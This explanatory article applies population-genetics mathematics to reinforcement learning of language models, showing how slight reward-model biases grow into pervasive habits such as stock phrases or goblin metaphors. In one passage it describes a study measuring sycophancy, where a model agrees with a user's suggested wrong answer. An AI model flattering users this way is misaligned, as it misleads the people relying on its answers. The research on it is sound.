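# How slight reward-model preferences grow into pervasive habits under reinforcement learning

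## Reinforcement learning as a change in the frequency of behaviours

Reinforcement learning comes late in the training of a large language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and then to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a set of prompts, a grader scores them, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The procedure changes how often the model writes what it already writes, rather than supplying new examples.

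Graders have unintended preferences. A grader may score answers that use bullet points, or a certain turn of phrase, slightly higher on average than equally good answers without them. The difference can be too small to notice in any one score, but after many updates the format or phrase can appear in most of the model's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such habit, frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins in metaphors, which the company traced to a reward meant to encourage a playful style. How a slight preference produces such a widespread habit is a question about frequencies and rates of change, and population genetics has had mathematics for such questions for about a century.

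The *policy* is the model being trained, which assigns probabilities to the possible responses to any prompt. A *rollout* is one response sampled from the policy during training. *Reward model* here means any grader of rollouts, whether it is a trained network, a language model with written instructions or a program that checks answers. A *habit* is a recognisable feature, such as a word, a format or a tactic, that is either present or absent in each rollout.

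### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the procedure used in most of the work discussed here. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with the others in the group. GRPO tends to use more responses per prompt than older methods because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a score is meaningful only relative to the others for the same prompt. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) sampled eight responses to each of 16 questions per update for 100 updates, or 12,800 responses per run. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a set of open-source models, reports using 32 responses per prompt.

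In an invented example, a model writes a group of eight responses to a prompt asking how vaccines work, and a reward model scores each out of ten. The habit is the phrase "think of it as", which appears in two of the responses. A response's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 6 and the standard deviation is 2.

| Response | Contains the phrase | Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
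|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 9 | +3 | +1.5 |
| 2 | yes | 5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | no | 9 | +3 | +1.5 |
| 4 | no | 7 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 5 | no | 5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 6 | no | 5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 7 | no | 5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 8 | no | 3 | −3 | −1.5 |

(The standard deviation here divides by eight. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the algorithm, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate. Dividing by seven instead gives a standard deviation of 2.14 and shrinks every advantage by about 6%.)

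Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores, so a difference that looks negligible on the reward model's scale can affect training as much as a large one, provided the other differences in the group are equally small. If the reward model had given 6.03, 5.99, 6.03, 6.01, 5.99, 5.99, 5.99 and 5.97, the advantages would have been the same. Implementations set a minimum for the divisor, which limits this effect, and some researchers have proposed dropping the division altogether. Without it, however, hard questions with only a few correct answers count for less, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

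If all eight scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example from the AI company Reflection, which wanted its model Beam to decline questions it could not answer. Reflection gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. The model learns to decline from a question only when the group of responses to it contains both refusals and wrong answers, so Reflection discarded questions whose responses all earned the same reward.

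The update then changes the network's weights. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the core of it as

Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where θ stands for the weights, η for the step size, G for the number of responses in the group, Aᵢ for the advantage of response yᵢ, and π(yᵢ | x) for the probability that the policy gives that response on prompt x. The gradient term, ∇ log π, is the direction in which to move the weights to make the response more probable. A positive advantage moves the weights that way and a negative one moves them the opposite way. Practical versions also limit how much credit one update can take for changing a response's probability, and often add a penalty for straying from an earlier model.

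The formula makes Response 1 more probable as a whole, with no separate term for the phrase. The +1.5 applies to the response's length, tone and facts alike. How the phrase's frequency changes depends on the sum of the advantages over the responses that contain it. Their advantages average +0.5, while those of the other six average −0.17, a difference of 0.67. This difference is the *standardised reward gap*, written g. It measures how many within-group standard deviations higher the responses with the habit score than those without it.

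With only two responses compared against six, the gap has a standard error of about 0.8, which is larger than the gap itself, so this group provides almost no evidence that the reward model favours the phrase. The update still acts on the gap. In the next group, the gap may well have the opposite sign. These random differences cancel only over many groups, leaving whatever consistent preference the reward model has.

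### Frequency and log-odds

The *frequency* of a habit, p, is the share of rollouts that show it. In the example it is two in eight, or 25%. A frequency is always relative to a set of prompts, since a phrase that is common in medical explanations may never appear in computer code.

Percentages are awkward for tracking a habit over time, because a rare habit can become ten times as common while rising by less than one percentage point. The *log-odds*, ln(p/(1−p)), puts rare and common habits on one scale.

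| Frequency | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.9 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.6 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | +4.6 |

A rise from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, and a rise from 10% to 50% adds 2.2. Someone reading a few dozen answers would notice only the second rise. If every update added the same amount to the log-odds, a habit growing from 0.1% to 99% of answers would reach 10% after about two fifths of the updates. Log-odds are also close to what training adjusts. When a policy chooses between two kinds of response, Rad and colleagues describe it by a single number z, which is the log-odds, with p = 1/(1+e⁻ᶻ).

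### Bias in the scorer, habit in the policy

A reward model's bias and a policy's habit need separate measurements. Researchers can measure the bias by scoring responses to the same prompt with and without a feature and comparing the average scores. Measuring the habit requires sampling responses from the policy and counting how often the feature appears. OpenAI reports that the playful-style reward favoured outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, which is evidence of a bias in the reward model. The 175% rise in ChatGPT's use of "goblin" after the launch of GPT-5.1 is a change in the policy's behaviour.

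A reward model can have a bias that nobody would notice by reading its scores. For example, if scores follow a bell curve and responses with a habit score a tenth of a standard deviation higher on average, a response with the habit outscores one without it about 53 times in a hundred.

A reward model's preference and a policy's habit can also exist without each other. A reward model may favour a phrase that the policy never writes, so training has no rollouts containing the phrase to reinforce. Reflection had this problem with refusals. The early policy rarely declined a question, so the company first added examples of declining to SFT. A policy may also come out of SFT with a phrase in a third of its answers, even though the reward model scores answers the same with or without it.

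### A dictionary between two fields

The comparison of learning with evolution is older than language models. In 1981, the psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed treating reinforcement in animals and natural selection as one mode of explanation, "selection by consequences" (Borgstede and Anselme, 2024). Borgstede and Anselme add that the idea seems to have changed little in what many behaviour analysts do, perhaps because "selection" sometimes serves as a mere synonym for "reinforcement". Genetic vocabulary could likewise change little in research on language models. It is useful only if it makes calculations possible, and several groups adopted it in 2026 for that purpose. The newest work, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait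 more common.

| Population genetics | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Population | The policy's distribution over responses |
| Individual | One rollout |
| Type | Responses with the habit, or responses without it |
| Fitness | Reward, relative to the rest of the group |
| Generation | One update |
| Drift, from a finite number of parents | Chance in which rollouts the policy happens to produce |

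Soubki and colleagues make the correspondence exact. They treat every pair of prompt and response as a member of a population, and an update as a reweighting of that population. The weight of a pair is its probability after the update divided by its probability before, so a response that goes from 2% to 3% has a weight of 1.5, much as an animal might leave 1.5 descendants on average. Strictly, this weight is the counterpart of fitness, and reward influences it. Treating reward itself as fitness does no harm as long as higher reward reliably leads to higher weight. Rad and colleagues derive a form of the replicator equation, the standard rule by which types of above-average fitness gain share.

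In genetics, *drift* means random change in frequency due to finite population size, not gradual movement in general. In training, the similar randomness comes from sampling a finite group of rollouts. Rad and colleagues show that its effect on the policy is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rollouts, so quadrupling the rollouts halves it. This randomness strongly affects rare habits, since a habit that appears in 1% of rollouts is absent from 92% of groups of eight and 72% of groups of 32.

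Unlike a biological population, however, a network has a single set of weights. Training uses rollouts to adjust those weights and then discards them, so the rollouts leave no offspring and the "population" exists only as a set of probabilities. Failure also has a different effect, because an animal that leaves no young merely contributes nothing to the next generation, whereas a rollout with a negative advantage pushes the policy away from similar responses.

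### What the dictionary assumes

The simplest mathematics of genetics applies to a habit under four assumptions: responses fall into types, a response keeps its type from one update to the next, an update that favours one type affects the others only by reducing their share, and fitness stays constant. Evidence from training runs can contradict any of these assumptions, and some are safer than others.

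It is easy to sort responses by whether they contain a particular word, but harder to sort them by whether they show a disposition. Rad and colleagues group the many possible ways of writing a solution into a small number of "reasoning modes" and add up the probabilities within each. Sycophancy is harder to group this way because it can't always be identified from a single response. When Soubki and colleagues gave a model arithmetic questions with a wrong answer suggested by a user, a response that agreed with the suggestion might have been flattery or an ordinary mistake. They therefore asked each question with two different wrong suggestions, and measured sycophancy as the difference between how often the model chose a given wrong answer when the user had suggested it and how often it chose that answer when the user had suggested the other one.

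When a habit is a feature of the text, a response keeps its type almost by definition. A reply that contains "think of it as" contains it whichever version of the model wrote it. The same may not hold for traits inside the network, because training may shift the internal direction that represents a concept, as Soubki and colleagues point out. In their own experiments on internal traits, they trained only the layers after the one they measured, so the measurement of a given response stayed the same.

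The idea that an update leaves other types unchanged looks the weakest. It would hold if the policy were a table with a separate entry for every prompt and response, like the 8,192-entry table that Soubki and colleagues used as a toy case. In a network, all responses depend on the same weights, so changing the probability of one response also changes the probability of related ones, including responses to prompts that were never in the batch. For instance, mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models also became more frequent in samples without the personality prompt to which the reward applied.

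A habit has constant fitness when the reward gap between responses with it and responses without it stays constant. The advantage of responses with the habit cannot stay constant, because once every response shows the habit, it puts none of them above the average. The gap can also change under GRPO, which divides rewards by a standard deviation that depends on the habit's frequency. For a grader that marks answers only right or wrong, Rad and colleagues find that the gap between right and wrong answers equals J/σ, where J is the share of right answers the grader passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With a perfect grader, the gap is 2 when half the answers are right and about 10 when one in a hundred is. The gap changes much less for slight preferences. If it is a tenth of a standard deviation, the habit adds so little to the spread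 of scores that its rise changes the gap by only about a tenth of one per cent.

The reward model may change as well. The original algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* included a step that retrains it as the policy changes. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a toy project, goes further by having a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, choose the reward for each of its own answers. Sixty runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they ended up behaving very differently. One became a Party loyalist, and another produced hyphenated word salad. Chance presumably started the divergence, but the scorer changed along with the policy, so these runs don't show how far they would have diverged by chance under a fixed reward.

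## Selection: how a small reward advantage becomes a growth rate

An update changes the probability of responses that contain a habit by some factor W₁, and the probability of all other responses by another factor, W₀. If the habit's frequency before the update is p, its odds go from p/(1−p) to pW₁/((1−p)W₀), so its log-odds rise by ln(W₁/W₀). This rise is the *selection coefficient*, s. When s is the same at every update, the log-odds after t updates are

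ln(pₜ/(1−pₜ)) = ln(p₀/(1−p₀)) + s·t

and the number of updates a habit needs to get from one frequency to another is the difference in log-odds divided by s.

A habit that appears in 0.1% of rollouts has log-odds of −6.91. If s is 0.01, each update adds 0.01 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.01. The habit then reaches 50% of rollouts after 691 updates and 99% after 1,150. The first update raises its frequency only from 0.1% to 0.101%, and even at 50%, where the frequency changes fastest, an update adds only a quarter of a percentage point.

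Doubling s halves these times. The starting frequency matters much less, because halving the starting odds subtracts only 0.69 from the log-odds, which adds just 69 updates at this s. These results hold only if s is constant, which depends on how the training algorithm turns advantages into probabilities. Rad and colleagues derive two update rules that differ on this point.

### The replicator equation

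One rule is the exponentiated-gradient step. It picks the new policy that has the highest average advantage after subtracting a cost for moving away from the current policy. With only two types of response, the new frequency q is the one that maximises

q·A₁ + (1−q)·A₀ − (1/η)·KL(q‖p)

Here A₁ is the average advantage of responses with the habit, A₀ is the average for the others, and η is the step size. KL(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which in this case equals q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)). Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

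ln(q/(1−q)) − ln(p/(1−p)) = η(A₁ − A₀) = ηg

where g is the standardised reward gap. So s = ηg, and s is constant for as long as g is.

For small steps, the change in frequency per update is approximately ηg·p(1−p). This is the two-type case of the *replicator equation*, dp/dt = p(f − f̄), where f is the fitness of a type and f̄ is the average fitness of the population. The factor 1−p appears because a habit raises the average as it becomes more common, which shrinks its advantage over that average.

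This equation was linked to reinforcement learning before it was applied to language models. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), a paper on learning agents that play games with each other, credits Bernasconi and colleagues with formally establishing the equation's connection to policy gradients.

### The squared-frequency law

GRPO, as Rad and colleagues model it, takes a plain gradient step instead. Let the policy's only adjustable number be the habit's log-odds, z. Raising z by a small amount changes ln p at the rate 1−p, and changes ln(1−p) at the rate −p. Responses with the habit make up a share p of the rollouts and the others make up 1−p, so the average change in z is

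Δz = η[p·(1−p)·A₁ − (1−p)·p·A₀] = ηg·p(1−p)

So s is now ηg·p(1−p), which shrinks as the habit gets rarer. Turning a change in log-odds into a change in frequency multiplies it by p(1−p) again:

dp/dt = ηg·[p(1−p)]²

The extra factor comes from sampling. Under the exponentiated-gradient rule, the log-odds move by the full ηg however rarely the policy produces the habit. Under the plain gradient, a response adds to the update only when the policy samples it, so a habit that appears in one rollout out of a thousand rarely contributes. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on how GRPO reduces the variety of correct answers, also observes that solutions the policy samples far less than once per group receive a negligible gradient.

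If ηg is constant, the time to go from p₀ to p under the law is exactly [F(p) − F(p₀)]/(ηg), where F(p) = 2·ln(p/(1−p)) + 1/(1−p) − 1/p. The table gives the number of updates needed when p starts at 0.1% and ηg = 0.01 in both rules.

| Frequency reached | Exponentiated gradient | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 231 | 90,500 |
| 10% | 471 | 100,000 |
| 50% | 691 | 101,300 |
| 90% | 910 | 102,600 |
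| 99% | 1,150 | 112,100 |

Part of the difference comes from giving both rules the same constant, since p(1−p) is never more than a quarter. If the plain-gradient rule had a constant of 0.04, the two rules would give the same growth rate at a frequency of 50%, and the climb from 0.1% to 50% would take about 25,300 updates. That is still 37 times as long as under the exponentiated gradient.

The starting frequency also matters far more under the plain gradient. While a habit is rare, the wait is roughly 1/(ηg·p₀), so halving the starting frequency doubles the wait. Raising it from 0.1% to 1% cuts the time to reach 50% from about 101,300 updates to 10,800. How often a model shows each habit after SFT could therefore determine which of the reward model's preferences ever become visible.

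### How far the law fits a real network

A language model does not have a single parameter for each habit, and several details change the law or its constant. If each of the two types has its own number in the softmax (the function that turns such numbers into probabilities), the update raises one and lowers the other, so the log-odds move twice as fast. The *Beam Model Technical Report* bases a forecast, described in a later section, on this doubled version.

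If each type consists of many variants with separate numbers, the movement is slower. Rad and colleagues find that the speed is proportional to the sum of two probabilities, one for each type. Each is the probability that two responses drawn from that type are the same variant. With one variant on each side the sum is 2, and with ten equally common variants on each side it is 0.2. For a habit such as "uses a metaphor", which can take thousands of forms, the formula would predict almost no movement. The actual movement is probably larger, because the variants share weights in a network and reinforcing one metaphor may well make others more likely.

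Practical algorithms limit how much credit one update can take, but this matters less. Rad and colleagues show that for small steps the limit's effect is of order η², so it leaves the law unchanged. They leave out momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into the next one. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh and Nimmaturi, 2026) includes momentum, as well as the lag that arises when a slightly older version of the policy has written the rollouts. The average reward then behaves like a damped spring, which can overshoot and swing back, whereas both of Rad and colleagues' rules can only move steadily in one direction under a constant gap.

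*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gives some direct support for selection between fixed types. It analyses a weighted mixture of unchanging policies in which gradient ascent adjusts only the weights, and proves that every policy whose average reward is below the maximum ends up with a weight of zero.

They then built such a mixture in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, using SFT to teach it to begin about half of its answers as "Alice" and half as "Bob". On questions with the label A, Alice answered correctly and Bob refused. Reinforcement learning on 480 of these questions brought Alice's share close to 100%, and accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. This is an easy case for selection, though, because Alice started at 50% and the gap in reward was large. Both update rules predict the outcome.

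### Why a habit can seem to appear suddenly

Under the plain gradient, a habit that starts at 0.1% of responses and grows to 50% spends about nine tenths of that time below 1%. In the table's example, a developer who tests the model every 5,000 updates would find the habit in 1.8% of responses after 95,000 updates, 10% after 100,000, and 97% after 105,000. The reward gap and the step size stay constant throughout, though the sudden rise might lead the developer to look for something that changed in the last few thousand updates.

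Constant selection also produces a late surge, though a milder one. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 38% of the total time needed to reach 99% under the exponentiated gradient, compared with only about 2% under the plain gradient.

A habit that the reward model disfavours also fades slowly. The plain gradient takes as long to reduce it from 1% to 0.1% as to raise a favoured habit from 0.1% to 1%, so traces of the disfavoured habit should remain at the end of most runs.

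Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, provide a rough test of whether rare behaviours start slowly. They rewarded models for producing one film quotation and, in a separate experiment, for solving one competition mathematics problem. The reward was essentially all or nothing. They trained each original model and a version that extra SFT had already made more likely to produce the target. If selection were constant, the same number of updates would add the same amount to the target's log-odds from either starting point.

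| Model and target | Frequency before | Frequency after | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation | 14.04% | 98.7% | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation | 0.48% | 10.0% | 3.1 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation | 7.96% | 92.5% | 5.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation | 0.31% | 0.71% | 0.8 |
| Qwen2-7B, quotation | 28.75% | 99.6% | 6.4 |
| Qwen2-7B, quotation | 3.52% | 99.9% | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 26.6% | 85.9% | 2.8 |
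| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 3.92% | 10.2% | 1.0 |

In three of the four pairs, the run with the higher starting frequency gained two to six times as much as the other, which is the direction the plain-gradient law predicts. In the Qwen2-7B pair, the run with the lower starting frequency gained more, but both runs ended close to 100%, so it had more room to rise. That lower-starting run was also the only one with a visible delay, with its frequency staying flat for 40 steps before rising sharply.

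The comparison cannot establish the squared-frequency law in particular, because any rule under which rare behaviours grow slowly would fit about as well. The extra SFT also changed more about the models than how often one behaviour appeared, and random fluctuation is large when a behaviour appears in one rollout in 300.

Clay and colleagues also avoided the slow start by rewarding partial success. When they replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that measured how close a response came to the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% instead of 10%. On the mathematics problem, the original model reached 92.2% when a judge gave credit for five intermediate results, compared with 10.2% when only the final answer counted. Partial successes are more common than complete ones, so selection can act on them from the beginning. The same may be true of unwanted habits that come in degrees. A reward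 model that scores florid prose higher can reinforce slightly florid answers long before the policy writes a very florid one.

### How normalisation enlarges a small gap

Both rules contain g, the gap in standard deviations, while a reward model's bias is a gap in raw points. The two are related through everything else that makes scores differ. Let δ be the raw gap, and let v be the standard deviation of scores among responses of the same type, assumed equal for both types. The variance of all the scores is then v² + p(1−p)δ², and

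g = δ / √(v² + p(1−p)δ²)

Suppose a reward model scores responses 0.02 points higher if they contain a certain phrase, and 1% of responses contain it. The table shows how g depends on the spread of the other scores.

| Spread of scores within each type (v) | Standardised gap (g) |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.01 |
| 0.2 points | 0.1 |
| 0.02 points | 1.0 |
| 0 points | 10 |

The reward model's preference is the same in every row, but the selection coefficient varies by a factor of a thousand. When the other scores do not differ, δ cancels and g becomes 1/√(p(1−p)). These figures are for very large groups. In a group of eight where one response contains the phrase and all the responses are otherwise equal, the gap is 3.0. Groups in which no response contains the phrase contribute nothing.

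This can happen in ordinary training when a small style score is added to a large score for correctness. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the phrase earns 0.02. In a group with four right and four wrong answers, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so the phrase is worth about 0.04 standard deviations if it is equally common in right and wrong answers. In a group where all eight answers are right and two contain the phrase, it is worth 2.3 standard deviations. The preference acts nearly 60 times as strongly on questions the model has already mastered. As the model improves, more of its groups will be like the second, so selection on style may get stronger during training even though the reward has not changed. A filter that discards groups with identical rewards would keep these groups, because the 0.02 points make their rewards differ.

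Leaving out the division prevents this. The phrase would then be worth 0.02 in both groups, which matches Rad and colleagues' calculation that the gap without division is the raw difference in average reward.

When the reward depends on one feature alone, normalisation also offsets some of the plain gradient's slowness. Putting g = 1/√(p(1−p)) into the squared-frequency law gives dp/dt = η[p(1−p)]^(3/2). With η = 0.01, a behaviour that starts at 0.1% reaches 50% after about 6,300 updates, compared with 101,300 when g stays at 1. Rad and colleagues use this form to explain why training makes most progress on questions of medium difficulty, since p rises fastest when half of the answers are right. Normalisation does not speed up a slight preference in this way when many other differences in quality also affect the reward, because g then hardly changes with the behaviour's frequency.

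### Noisy graders: direction and speed

Many graders only pass or fail a response, and they make mistakes. With such a grader, g is J/σ: the share of right answers passed minus the share of wrong answers passed, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a is the share of right answers, the plain-gradient law becomes

da/dt = η·(J/σ)·[a(1−a)]²

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J alone determines whether the model gets better or worse. The size of J affects only how fast this happens. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate". A grader that passes 55% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones is nearly useless for judging a single answer, but in this theory enough training with it produces the same result as training with a perfect grader.

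To test the theory, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python programming problems with unit tests. They treated the test results as correct and then randomly flipped some of them, at rates chosen to produce different values of J. Each run used groups of eight responses and 1,410 updates, with no reference penalty. They ran every setting five times and measured accuracy on 594 other problems, of which the untrained model solved about 12.8% on the first attempt. The last column of the table gives J/σ at that starting accuracy, as a multiple of its value for a perfect grader.

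| J | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Accuracy after training | Predicted starting speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | 0.23 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | 0 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −0.07 |

As predicted, accuracy rose at every positive J, hardly moved at zero and collapsed at −0.1. The formula also explains why the two graders with a J of 0.3 differed. A grader that never passes a wrong answer passes very few answers overall, which makes σ small and the gap large.

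That grader did worse than the one with a J of 0.7, even though the formula gives them the same starting speed. One likely reason is the size of the groups. If all the problems were equally hard, the grader would pass only about 4% of answers at the start, so nearly three quarters of the groups of eight would contain no pass, and the model would learn nothing from them.

The collapse at J = −0.1 is much harder to reconcile with the predicted speeds. It should have begun at about a fifteenth of the speed of learning from a perfect grader, but accuracy fell by 4.5 in log-odds, while the perfect grader raised it by only 0.6. To explain some of the asymmetry, Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write longer responses. Their software gave no reward to responses it cut off at the maximum length, which would make the effective J even lower. The experiment is good evidence that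 the sign of J sets the direction, but much weaker evidence for the speed formula.

It also leaves open whether noisy and perfect graders lead to the same final accuracy. The runs stopped while their accuracies still differed, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where the curves would have ended.

Equation 9 of the paper appears to contain a misprint. It makes the ratio of noisy to noise-free speed proportional to 1/J, which would mean that a worse grader trains the model faster. According to the text that follows, a J of 0.5 requires roughly twice as many steps, so the speed should be proportional to J and the number of steps to 1/J. Dividing the paper's equations of motion gives an exact speed ratio of J·√(a(1−a))/σ. For a grader that misjudges a quarter of right answers and a quarter of wrong ones, J is 0.5, and the ratio is one half when the model gets half of its answers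 right. At an accuracy of 12.8%, the ratio is 0.36, so training takes nearly three times as long.

The same calculation works for a habit if we replace "right" with "contains the habit". A grader that passes 52% of responses with a phrase and 50% of those without it has a J of 0.02 for the phrase. With σ close to 0.5, g is about 0.04, and the phrase should spread. Rad and colleagues flipped verdicts independently of what the answers looked like, so their noise could not favour any style. A real reward model's mistakes often correlate with features such as length or format. Its J can then be positive for both correctness and a pointless phrase, and training will increase both.

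### The limit set by a reference penalty

So far, nothing stops a favoured habit short of 100%. Many training runs include a *reference penalty*, a cost for moving away from a fixed earlier model, usually the one that came out of SFT. Clay and colleagues write the standard objective as the expected reward minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from this reference, with a constant that sets how much the reward counts. Put in terms of a penalty weight β and two types of response, training looks for the frequency q that maximises

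q·R₁ + (1−q)·R₀ − β·KL(q‖p_ref)

where R₁ and R₀ are the average rewards with and without the habit, and p_ref is its frequency in the reference model. The expression has the same form as the one for the exponentiated-gradient step, so the same derivative gives the optimum:

ln(q/(1−q)) = ln(p_ref/(1−p_ref)) + (R₁ − R₀)/β

The penalty limits the rise in log-odds to the reward gap divided by β. The limits below are for a habit that appears in 1% of the reference model's responses and has a reward gap of 0.1.

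| Penalty weight (β) | Rise in log-odds | Frequency at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 6.9% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 99.6% |

Reducing the penalty to a fifth turns an occasional habit into a nearly universal one. The penalty has such a large effect because β divides the reward gap inside an exponential, so the odds grow by a factor of 7 at β = 0.05 and by a factor of 22,000 at β = 0.01. A developer who chooses β by watching the overall reward could easily cross this range without noticing that one phrase has become much more frequent.

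The formula is exact if the other differences in reward have the same distribution in responses with and without the habit. The gap must also be in the units the algorithm uses. If the algorithm standardises rewards before applying the penalty, as GRPO does, the relevant gap is g, so standardising raises the limit as well as the speed. A raw preference of 0.02 points counts as 0.1 when the other scores have a standard deviation of 0.2.

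This penalty is easy to confuse with the divergence term in the exponentiated-gradient step, and Rad and colleagues add to the confusion by labelling the replicator equation "GRPO with KL regularization". The divergence term measures distance from the current policy, which changes with every update. It limits the rise in log-odds to ηg per step, but the total rise after t updates is ηg·t, which has no upper limit. A reference penalty limits the total rise because it measures distance from a fixed model. If a developer replaces the reference with the current policy partway through training, the habit's log-odds can rise by another (R₁ − R₀)/β from their new level.

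Rad and colleagues analyse a true reference penalty separately and show that any positive β gives a single stable frequency between 0 and 100%. Their equation puts this frequency closer to the reference than the formula above does, because its reward term comes from the plain gradient and shrinks by p(1−p) when a habit is rare, while its penalty term comes from the replicator equation and does not. An algorithm that takes the plain gradient of the whole objective multiplies both terms by p(1−p). The factor then cancels where the terms balance, and the limit is again the reward gap divided by β.

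A run may also end long before a habit reaches its limit. Under the exponentiated gradient with small steps, the penalty slows a habit's growth in proportion to how far its log-odds have already risen. Suppose the reward gap of 0.1 gives an initial s of 0.01. With no penalty, the habit goes from 1% to 50% in 460 updates. With β = 0.01, this takes 615 updates. With β = 0.05, the habit never reaches 50%. Its limit is 6.9%, and after 600 updates it has covered 95% of the distance to that limit in log-odds.

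## Drift and fixation: when chance decides which habit stays

The growth laws for selection describe what happens on average. Drift, the random change from sampling a limited number of rollouts, can spread a habit that the reward model doesn't favour, or hold back one that it does. Geneticists have formulas for how often chance overrides selection.

### The Wright–Fisher model

The standard model, named after the geneticists Sewall Wright and R. A. Fisher, has a population of N individuals, each belonging to one of two types. To form the next generation, each of N offspring copies the type of a randomly chosen parent, and several offspring may have the same parent. If a type has frequency p, its frequency in the next generation is p on average, with a variance of

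p(1−p)/N

With 1,000 individuals, the standard deviation of the change in frequency per generation is 1.6 percentage points for a type at 50% and 0.3 points for a type at 1%. Nothing pulls the frequency back to its starting value, so the changes accumulate until the type vanishes or takes over. *Structural Drift* explains that frequencies of 0% and 100% are absorbing states because random copying cannot bring back a type that no parent has.

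The chance that a neutral type takes over equals its starting frequency. Suppose a type that starts at 5% ends at 100% with probability u and at 0% otherwise. Its average final frequency is u, and random copying doesn't change the average, so u must be 5%. With N individuals and a starting frequency of p, it takes an average of −2N[p·ln p + (1−p)·ln(1−p)] generations until only one type is left. For 1,000 individuals starting from an even split, that is about 1,400 generations.

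### Kimura's formula for a favoured type

Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived a general formula for the chance of fixation:

u(p) = ∫₀ᵖ w(x) dx / ∫₀¹ w(x) dx, where w(x) = exp(−∫ 2M/V dx)

M is the average change in frequency per generation and V is the variance of that change, both at frequency x. The outcome depends on the ratio of M to V, so making both ten times smaller only delays it.

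For a type with selection coefficient s in the Wright–Fisher model, M is s·x(1−x) and V is x(1−x)/N. The factor x(1−x) cancels, which leaves 2M/V = 2Ns, and the formula becomes

u = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

This is the haploid form, for organisms with one copy of each gene. Kimura wrote it with 4Ns because N diploid individuals carry 2N copies. The simulation study *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* covers both cases by including the number of copies per individual.

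If N = 1,000 and s = 0.01, a single copy starts at a frequency of 0.1%, and u is 1 − e^(−0.02), or about 2%. Despite its advantage, the type dies out about 98% of the time, usually while only a few individuals carry it. If the type starts at 5%, u is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. If it starts at 50%, it almost never dies out. For a single copy in a large population, the formula gives approximately 2s, a result J. B. S. Haldane obtained in 1927.

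### The nearly neutral zone

Population size and selection coefficient enter the formula only as their product, Ns. The table gives the chance of fixation for several values.

| Ns | Starting at 5% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.6% | 27% |
| 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 52% |
| 1 | 11% | 73% |
| 10 | 63% | 99.995% |
| 100 | 99.995% | practically 100% |

When Ns is 0.1, selection hardly changes a type's odds of taking over. When Ns is 1, a favoured type that starts at 5% is twice as likely to take over as a neutral one, but it still dies out nearly nine times in ten. Tomoko Ohta's nearly neutral theory concerns mutations in this range. *The Case for Junk DNA* summarises the theory as saying that slightly good or bad mutations behave as if they were neutral when |s| is smaller than 1/Nₑ. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* describes a gradual transition, in which chance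 decides the outcome when |Nₑs| is far below 1 and selection decides it when |Nₑs| is far above 10.

Nₑ is the *effective population size*, the size of an ideal Wright–Fisher population that would drift as fast as the real one. It is usually much smaller than the number of individuals, for example when a few parents produce most of the offspring.

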